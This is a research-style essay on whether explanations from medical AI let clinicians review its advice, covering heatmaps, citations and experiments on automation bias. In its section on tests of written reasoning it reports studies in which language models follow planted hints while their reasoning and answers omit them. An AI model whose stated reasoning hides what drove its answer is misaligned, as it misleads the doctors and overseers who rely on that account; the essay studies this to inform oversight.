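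*Heatmaps* colour the parts of an image that most affect the model's score. One method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a picture of a dog with two heatmaps that look essentially the same, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a flute. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Image software is outside the exemption, but a similar method can highlight words in a doctor's notes. If it highlights "chest pain" in the phrase "denies chest pain", the reader cannot tell whether the model took account of "denies".

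*Example-based explanations* show the doctor similar past patients. Partway through its computation, a neural network turns each patient's data into a long list of numbers, and a search finds the past patients whose numbers are closest to the current patient's. The doctor sees their outcomes and may notice, for example, that they were all 30 years younger than the current patient. But it remains unclear why their numbers were close, and those patients may have had no special influence on the output. They do influence it directly if the model makes its prediction by averaging their outcomes.

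A language model can also give a *rationale*, which is an explanation written after its answer. The model generates the rationale like any other text, from the question and answer that precede it. The rationale may be a good argument for the answer, but nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

*Written reasoning*, also known as chain of thought, comes before the answer. The model generates the answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. However, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) notes that products often hide the reasoning from users, show a summary by a smaller model instead, or display only a label such as "analysing".

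To produce *retrieved citations*, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with markers that point to them. A marker does not prove that the statement came from the passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside such a system and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the passage was the statement's source.

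### Tests of written reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output. Researchers usually cannot see what determined it, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

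In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail was not evidence of honesty.

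Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended little on model size.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same responses in a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. So no single figure is a model's faithfulness score, but even in the better results, the reasoning omits a decisive influence in a substantial share of cases.

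How often a hint was mentioned in the reasoning also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% for an illicitly obtained answer key, but only 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion. The professor's opinion is more relevant to medicine, because patient records contain many opinions from other doctors. If a referral letter suggests anxiety, a model may repeat the diagnosis and justify it entirely from the symptoms. The reviewing doctor would then mistake one opinion for two independent ones that agree.

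A rougher keyword count suggests that users see even less. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A developer that shows doctors only the answer may be leaving out the most useful part of the explanation.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the medical reasoning of three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the models gave up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a fact from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted facts one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

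That does not make the other 90% of the steps false. If a patient has a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in one lung, pneumonia remains likely after any one of these is removed, even if the model used all three. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also objects that removing single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Removing steps also turned wrong answers into right ones proportionately more often than the reverse, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. But only ChatGPT's result was clearly different from zero, and it had initially answered just eight questions wrong.

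The hint test is harder to dismiss. It added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in about half of the cases. An instruction-following model may reasonably treat such a line as information from the user, so the failure to mention the hint is stronger evidence than the high rate of compliance. In a separate test, the position of the correct answer had little effect on any of the models. Newer models may do better on these tests, but a developer would have to test its own product to find out.

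Researchers can sometimes examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on its written reasoning. A probe is a small program that learns to detect a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint before it had written any reasoning. The probes were as accurate as another language model that read the full reasoning. Probes therefore give partial access to an opaque model, so premise 2 is slightly too strong. But a probe detects only the influence it was trained to find, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital seldom has.

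Written reasoning can still help a reviewer, although it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of what the model took into account. An unfaithful argument can be a good one, and a doctor can check its facts and logic as if a colleague had written it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists judge whether an answer was right, as the next section discusses.

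### Tests of citations

Citations do not need to be faithful either. A passage the model did not use to produce a statement can still justify it, as long as the passage exists and supports the whole statement.

Older systems often gave irrelevant or inaccurate references and made claims that their sources did not fully support. *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (2026) examined 2,000 references from five free chatbots. The references scored an average of 0.29 on a scale of relevance and bibliographic accuracy that ran from 0 to 1.25. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises the results of Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support from the models' own sources. Even GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported.

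*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more demanding task. It gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections from four clinical guidelines. Each model had to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked the quotations for accuracy, and another language model judged whether they supported the claims. Its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

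| | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported | Claims fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The better models could nearly always quote accurately, but the quotation often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week, but the quoted passage supported only the aspirin and the dose, not the starting date. Other claims overstated the strength of a recommendation or extended advice to patients the guideline did not cover. Only two of about 7,000 claims were outright contradictions.

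For the last column, the researchers searched the text the model had been given for the missing support and usually found it, so the models had mostly just failed to quote it. Claude Opus 5 made about three claims per answer, so a busy doctor could confirm roughly one on the spot but would still have to look up the other two. Explicitly telling the models to support every point improved most of the results, which suggests that developers can fix much of the problem.

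The questions were synthetic, and the guidelines contained the answers, so real cases are likely to be harder. A quotation shows that the guideline contains the claim, but not that the guideline is current or applies to the patient. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that apparent support from a source could also lead physicians to accept wrong advice.

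### Whether explanations help with individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanation methods can help people understand how a medical AI model behaves in general, but not decide whether to trust it for a particular patient. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the objection, users often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they rely on intuition. Ghassemi has since argued that explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

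Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". The doctor receives a plausible explanation that may have no causal connection to the prediction, and overestimates how well they understand the model. Two nearly identical patients may get very different explanations. After an accident, the explanation may hinder the investigation, because it only approximates the function that produced the decision. Babic and colleagues would have regulators put more weight on clinical trials, which a later section examines.

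Cinà and colleagues reply that much of this applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney cannot know whether the model also detected a kidney. The inputs in a medical record have clear meanings, so if the explanation highlights body-mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons. They add that scientists often misuse statistical significance tests too, and that the remedy is to train scientists better rather than abandon the tests.

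The reply is right about records, but it justifies using an explanation only to find reasons to doubt a recommendation, not to confirm one. If a model's top reason for predicting a bleed is the hour someone ordered a blood test, the doctor has good grounds for suspicion. If the top reasons are age and creatinine, the doctor learns much less, because a faulty model could easily produce the same list. The mammogram tool's developer could therefore supply the missing key variables as SHAP values and still leave the doctor unable to confirm a recommendation.

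### The case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of such a model would be identical to it, making the model unnecessary. An imperfect explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. If explanations match the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong.

Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output can misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that used race to predict COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

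Rudin's argument counts against any explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. It does not rule out narrower statements that are exactly true, such as that the predicted risk falls from 30% to 12% if the patient's creatinine is changed to a typical value. But a doctor would need a great many such statements to judge a model with 200 inputs.

According to Rudin, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on data that come as a table of meaningful variables. She therefore calls the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, a myth for such data. In her work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and seeing what a model was doing helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs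 more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. A reviewer can check the few facts used by the three rules much more reliably.

Babic and colleagues accept much of this for simple records but not for images or genetic sequences, where requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning. Cinà and colleagues also think simpler models sometimes perform worse, though they cite a stroke predictor that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to follow as an ordinary clinical score. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), judged building interpretable models more promising than explaining opaque ones afterwards or trusting them for their reliability.

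The exemption strengthens Rudin's position because its first condition excludes scans and sensor signals, the inputs for which opaque models have the clearest advantage. Much of the remaining data is age, weight, diagnoses and laboratory results. A developer who wants to sell an exempt risk score built on an opaque model should at least have to show that a simple score does worse. If the simple score does only slightly worse, it may still be the better product, since a doctor can see what it leaves out and adjust for it. Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy when fairness is at stake, for example in deciding which patients get scarce dialysis machines.

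Rudin's comparison does not extend to language models, because no short list of rules can answer an open question about a patient's notes. But a simpler system can carry out the last step. In a method by Lyu and colleagues that Young describes, the language model translates a question into a short program, and an ordinary computer runs it. The program shows exactly how the answer follows from the inputs. The translation may still be wrong, but a reader can check it by comparing the program with the question. This works for doses and eligibility criteria, but not for open-ended judgments that nobody can write as a program.

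### Which recommendations can pass

A professional can review an opaque model's recommendation if it comes with grounds that would support it no matter who made it, if the professional can check those grounds without trusting the model, and if the professional has a realistic way to find what the model left out. This is true however opaque the model is. For example, a professional can review a huge neural network's recommendation when it recommends a dose that follows from the drug label, warns of an interaction listed in a reference work, or suggests a cheap test for a disease that fits the symptoms.

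A person can only partly review a ranking of treatments unless the developer discloses a scoring rule that they can use to check the order. A diagnosis is similar because, even when the findings support it well, the doctor also has to consider what else could explain them, ideally before reading the model's argument.

A risk estimate from an opaque model with 200 variables fails the requirement for independent review unless its validation evidence counts as the basis. The doctor can correct the inputs, rerun the model and reject a prediction that depends on something absurd. These checks catch gross errors, but they cannot show whether a risk estimate of 23% should have been 12%. The doctor can still review a recommendation to phone a frail patient a week after discharge, even if the 23% is wrong, because the call is easy to justify without the model. If the software instead recommends keeping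 the patient in hospital, and the 23% is the only reason, the doctor can review only the model's record.

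## What experiments show about clinicians who review AI advice

A clinician who has everything needed to review a recommendation may still miss an error in it. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. Few studies report both the detection rate (how often clinicians catch wrong advice) and the wrongful override rate (how often they reject correct advice), but several publish enough counts to calculate both.

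### Two experiments from 2023

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A simulated system, which the radiologists believed was a new AI product, suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

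Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Even the very experienced readers failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The inexperienced readers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions but also replaced about a fifth of the right ones with wrong categories. At these rates, about 38% of the inexperienced readers' ratings were wrong, compared with 30% if they had accepted all 40 suggestions.

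The readings did not affect patients, and deployed systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without advice.

The other early experiment tested whether an explanation would help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians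 could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps of the X-rays.

On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference between those two figures could easily be chance.

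This is discouraging even for the use of explanations to find reasons to doubt AI advice, because these heatmaps did reveal one. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation was that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before they can use it. Some may therefore have misunderstood the heatmap rather than failed to look at it.

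### Planted errors in language-model advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions and conventional reference material if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

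Physicians who received error-free AI suggestions ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received suggestions with deliberate errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points.

The 76.1% is an average over all six cases, three of which had good advice. If the physicians did as well on those three as the other group did, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. Both figures are much higher than the radiologists' in the mammography experiment, but these physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and could look things up. Some also never opened the suggestion, so their correct answers don't show that they detected an error in it. The trial cannot show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez points out.

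Planted errors also differ from real ones. A researcher can put a mistake in a case that doctors find easy, whereas software often makes its mistakes in cases that doctors find hard too. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied errors that the software made on its own. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed a changing list of likely diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant ran hidden from the doctor, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

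Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 65% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if the doctor could not. Much of the agreement therefore arose because doctors and the assistant made the same mistakes independently. After adjustment, showing the suggestion increased matching by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), which suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

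In the same data, when the suggestion was right, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations with the display (82%) and 47 of 73 without it (64%). Showing the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. This gives no sign that doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, though the numbers are too small to rule out some ability to do so.

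Few doctors reached the right diagnosis when the software suggested a wrong one. Their first diagnosis was right in 79 assisted consultations. If 73 of those diagnoses matched a right suggestion, at most six came from the 51 consultations with a wrong suggestion, a detection rate of 12% or less. By the same reasoning, the rate was at most 30% for doctors who worked without the display.

These figures are probably worse than they would be in a clinic. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the doctors could not order laboratory tests or scans, or look anything up. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, so one who put the software's wrong answer first may have listed the right one second, and in a clinic would have discovered the mistake when test results came back. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

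### Whether citations lead to checking

Citations should make checking easier, since the doctor doesn't have to search for the relevant passage. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians who treat skin disease, from 21 countries. They answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer chosen by a language model, Llama-4 Scout, with up to five passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and then kept or changed their own.

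The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

The published counts imply that the software was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and it is possible to follow what happened to each group:

- In 44 decisions, the physician had also started with a wrong answer. None of these ended up right.
- In 17, the physician started with the right answer and gave it up.
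- In 31, the physician started with the right answer and kept it.

Physicians detected 31 of the software's 92 errors, or 34%. In most of the cases they missed, the physician did not know the answer to begin with, so more scepticism towards the software would not have supplied it. When the software was right, the physician's final answer was wrong in 67 of 644 decisions, a wrongful override rate of 10%.

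Citations made the largest difference in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the software was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the cited passages supported the software's answer, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one passage seemed supportive.

A genuine passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it is about the right disease and the right drug but lacks the fact that settles the question. A physician who reads it learns that the answer is consistent with the source, but needs to know whether the source rules out the alternatives. Physicians also have good reason to be reassured by a supportive passage, since the software was right for 93% of questions where most raters found a supportive citation and for 66% of the others. A doctor who trusts well-supported answers will usually be right, which makes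 the exceptions hard to spot.

The 8 out of 23 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The researchers did not randomize the quality of the citations, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the software's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have rated the cited passage generously, so their ratings may partly be a result of being persuaded rather than the cause.

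The experiment also made physicians unusually likely to read the citations, because it required them to rate every passage and highlighted the relevant sentences. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to verify it. Doctors presumably check sources more often because a patient's safety is at stake, but clinics seldom require it. However, a doctor in a clinic can open the whole guideline, whereas participants in the study were told not to consult anything else.

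### Which explanations help

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

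| Format | Advice that was right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from those in which it was not.

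Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, which the researchers attribute to radiologists being better able to judge whether the advice was right. That plausibly explains its advantage over the ranked list, but not over answers with almost no explanation. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with almost no explanation, so the reasoning did not help them catch more errors. Its advantage over the bare answer seems to have come from radiologists accepting right advice more readily and from the advice itself being better, since asking GPT-4 to reason also made it more accurate.

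Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the advice in a statistical model. The advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but they note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference.

Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis more than twice as often when it topped a ranked list as when it was presented alone. This is surprising because the FDA assumed in 2022 that users accept a single answer more readily than one from a list. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. One trial is not enough to reverse the FDA's assumption, particularly since GPT-4 was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning.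 Some of these cases may also have been more misleading than others.

In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five real admission records each. The doctors diagnosed each case first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after seeing the model's reasoning and analysis. The suggestions improved their scores, but the reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

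When the model's list of ten diagnoses left out the right disease, the doctors' scores usually stayed the same or fell, even when they read the model's reasoning. That reasoning supported only wrong diagnoses, so it is not surprising that it seldom led doctors to the right one. Yu and colleagues say the model misled physicians, but their measure counts an unchanged score as a failure to improve, so it cannot distinguish doctors whom the list misled from those it merely failed to help.

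Another approach is to explain a prediction in the terms specialists use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that pointed out the features dermatologists look for in a suspicious mole. Compared with the same support without explanations, it increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reported a gain in accuracy, so the first result should not be taken as final. But if an explanation raises confidence without improving accuracy, errors become harder to catch, because a more confident doctor has less reason to look again.

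### Expertise and the order of judgment

The clearest case of clinicians resisting wrong advice comes from a study that compared them with the public. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI model. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a plain-language explanation from a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*).

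Among lay people, the plain-language explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Physicians' accuracy remained stable even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who had clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than physicians did.

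Orson Xu, the lead researcher, attributed the difference to what people can do with an explanation. An expert can compare it with what they already know, but a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence, so the same text can help one reader and harm another.

The physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view, and they deferred most when the answer came with a language model's explanation. This is a weakness in the independent-review criterion, because it lets software show its answer first. The results of the studies of citations and of rare blood diseases may also be too optimistic, since doctors in both had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

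Expertise helped in other experiments too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents on written breast-imaging cases and found that those at the higher level of training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level. The study was small and used text instead of scans, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers caught more than twice as large a share of the wrong suggestions as beginners did.

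But experience did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Nearly half of the physicians in the citation study had at least ten years of experience after residency, and the group as a whole still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the software contradicted. Protection seems to come from knowing enough about the particular case to notice that something is wrong.

The clinicians who are worst at rejecting bad advice often have the most to gain from good advice. In the rare-disease study, the software raised less experienced doctors to a level not clearly different from that of the blood specialists, who did not improve significantly. Cusacovich and colleagues likewise found that the assistant improved accuracy by 35 points among the doctors who did worst without it and made no clear difference to the best. It also helped most in the hardest cases and slightly reduced accuracy in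 the easiest. Both of Cusacovich and colleagues' comparisons probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers measured ability and difficulty from the same unassisted consultations they used as the baseline. A doctor who was unlucky in those consultations would count as weak and then appear to improve with the assistant.

Under the exemption, a hospital could therefore restrict a tool to specialists, who would review its advice carefully but benefit little from it, or give it to other clinicians, who would benefit more but review it less carefully.

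### The cost of checking

Sánchez proposes that AI works best where its output is easy to check. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at the marked spot. Checking a proposed diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, so a busy doctor has to either work through the whole case or trust the answer. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested directly.

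*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research showing that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. The results of the two trials are consistent with this. The doctors in Madrid, who could not look anything up, rarely recovered from a wrong suggestion, while the physicians in Pakistan, who had reference material and plenty of time, were right in more than half of the cases with planted errors. However, the trials differ in many other ways, including case difficulty.

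Omissions are the hardest AI errors to check for, because nothing on the screen prompts a check. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect is real, software can make doctors less vigilant even where it gives no advice, and a requirement to explain recommendations does not address this problem.

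In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. This suggests that automation bias is partly an ordinary willingness to take advice when uncertain, which is often sensible. A family doctor also has limited means of checking a cardiologist's recommendation, but the cardiologist is licensed and accountable for the advice, while exempt software has had no comparable examination.

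### Detection and override rates compared

The following estimates put the results on the same scale. The detection rate for the radiology trial is a maximum, because the trial reports only whether radiologists followed the advice, and a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

| Clinicians and task | Share of advice that was wrong | Detection rate | Wrongful override rate |
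|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| AI-trained physicians, written cases | 50% | 54–62% (estimated) | about 10% |
| Family doctors, simulated consultations | 36% | at most 12% | 11–18% |
| Physicians, skin questions with citations | 13% | 34% | 10% |
| Radiologists, single diagnosis | 25% | at most 69–75% | 10–19% |
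| Radiologists, ranked list | 35% | at most 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 20% | at most 70% | 6–9% |

The wrongful override rate for the AI-trained physicians comes from the group that received error-free suggestions, and it includes physicians who never consulted those suggestions. The figures for the family doctors cover only their first diagnosis.

The detection rates vary too much for one number to describe how well clinicians review AI. The override rates vary less, and only one group's could be much below 10%. By the earlier formula for when review reduces errors, 10% is high for a reviewer of accurate software. The physicians in the citation study would improve on software only if it were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and theirs was wrong about 13% of the time. For the very experienced mammogram readers, the threshold was about 28%, which was close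 to their software's error rate.

In the citation study, physicians were considerably more accurate with the software than without it, so the advice was useful to them. The formula measures only whether their review improved on the software's answers, so this result does not mean that hospitals should remove the doctor. A later section considers what follows when the software alone does better.

### From simulated cases to practice

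Nearly all of these experiments used more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, because a study with two errors in 1,000 recommendations would need an enormous number of participants. This makes it hard to know how the detection rates would carry over to practice. Detection could be worse there, because a doctor who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row has much less reason to check the next one than a doctor who has seen three bad suggestions in six cases. This remains a guess, since none of the studies above varied the frequency of errors while keeping everything else the same. A pathology experiment mentioned earlier found automation bias only about 7% of the time, which shows how much the results depend on the task and the measure.

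Other differences between an experiment and a clinic could work in either direction:

- A real patient gives the doctor more reason to be careful, and the doctor can ask another question, order a test or see the patient again.
- The doctor also has other patients waiting. In an editorial on the heatmap study, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that the usual time pressures would probably compound errors from automation bias, as AuntMinnieEurope reports.
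- Participants in an experiment know that somebody is watching how they use the software, which may make them more suspicious than usual.

The best evidence from real care suggests that clinicians do not blindly copy AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, some patients used a chatbot that took their history and wrote the specialist a referral report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers could not tell the specialists' own notes for these patients from the notes for patients who had not used the chatbot, and they found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If specialists had simply adopted the reports, the notes should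 have differed.

The result is reassuring but does not show that the specialists caught errors. Where there were specialists' notes to compare, the reports largely agreed with them and clearly disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. If a report matches what the specialist would have written anyway, copying it cannot be detected. The researchers did not plant errors or follow what happened after a wrong report. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations with the patients who had used the chatbot on their own were 29% shorter. Of the 72 specialists who found the system useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of the most valuable features, which is slightly at odds with the finding that the suggestions made no detectable difference.

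In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, summarised by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Radiologists can evidently be very susceptible to wrong suggestions in an experiment and still do better with AI in practice, when the system is good and its errors are rare. Because the trial measured the combined result of radiologists and AI, it does not show how often radiologists noticed that the AI was wrong.

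A single-session experiment also cannot measure how a reviewer's skill changes over months of use. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so a change in the patients could explain the fall. If reliance on AI caused it, the doctors may become less able to catch the AI's errors the longer they use it.

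## Similar tests in other laws and professions

Like the US Congress, legislatures and courts elsewhere have given legal weight to a person's review of software output, in decisions about loans, job applications, exam marks and prison sentences. The reviewer in these cases may have much less information to judge by than a doctor does.

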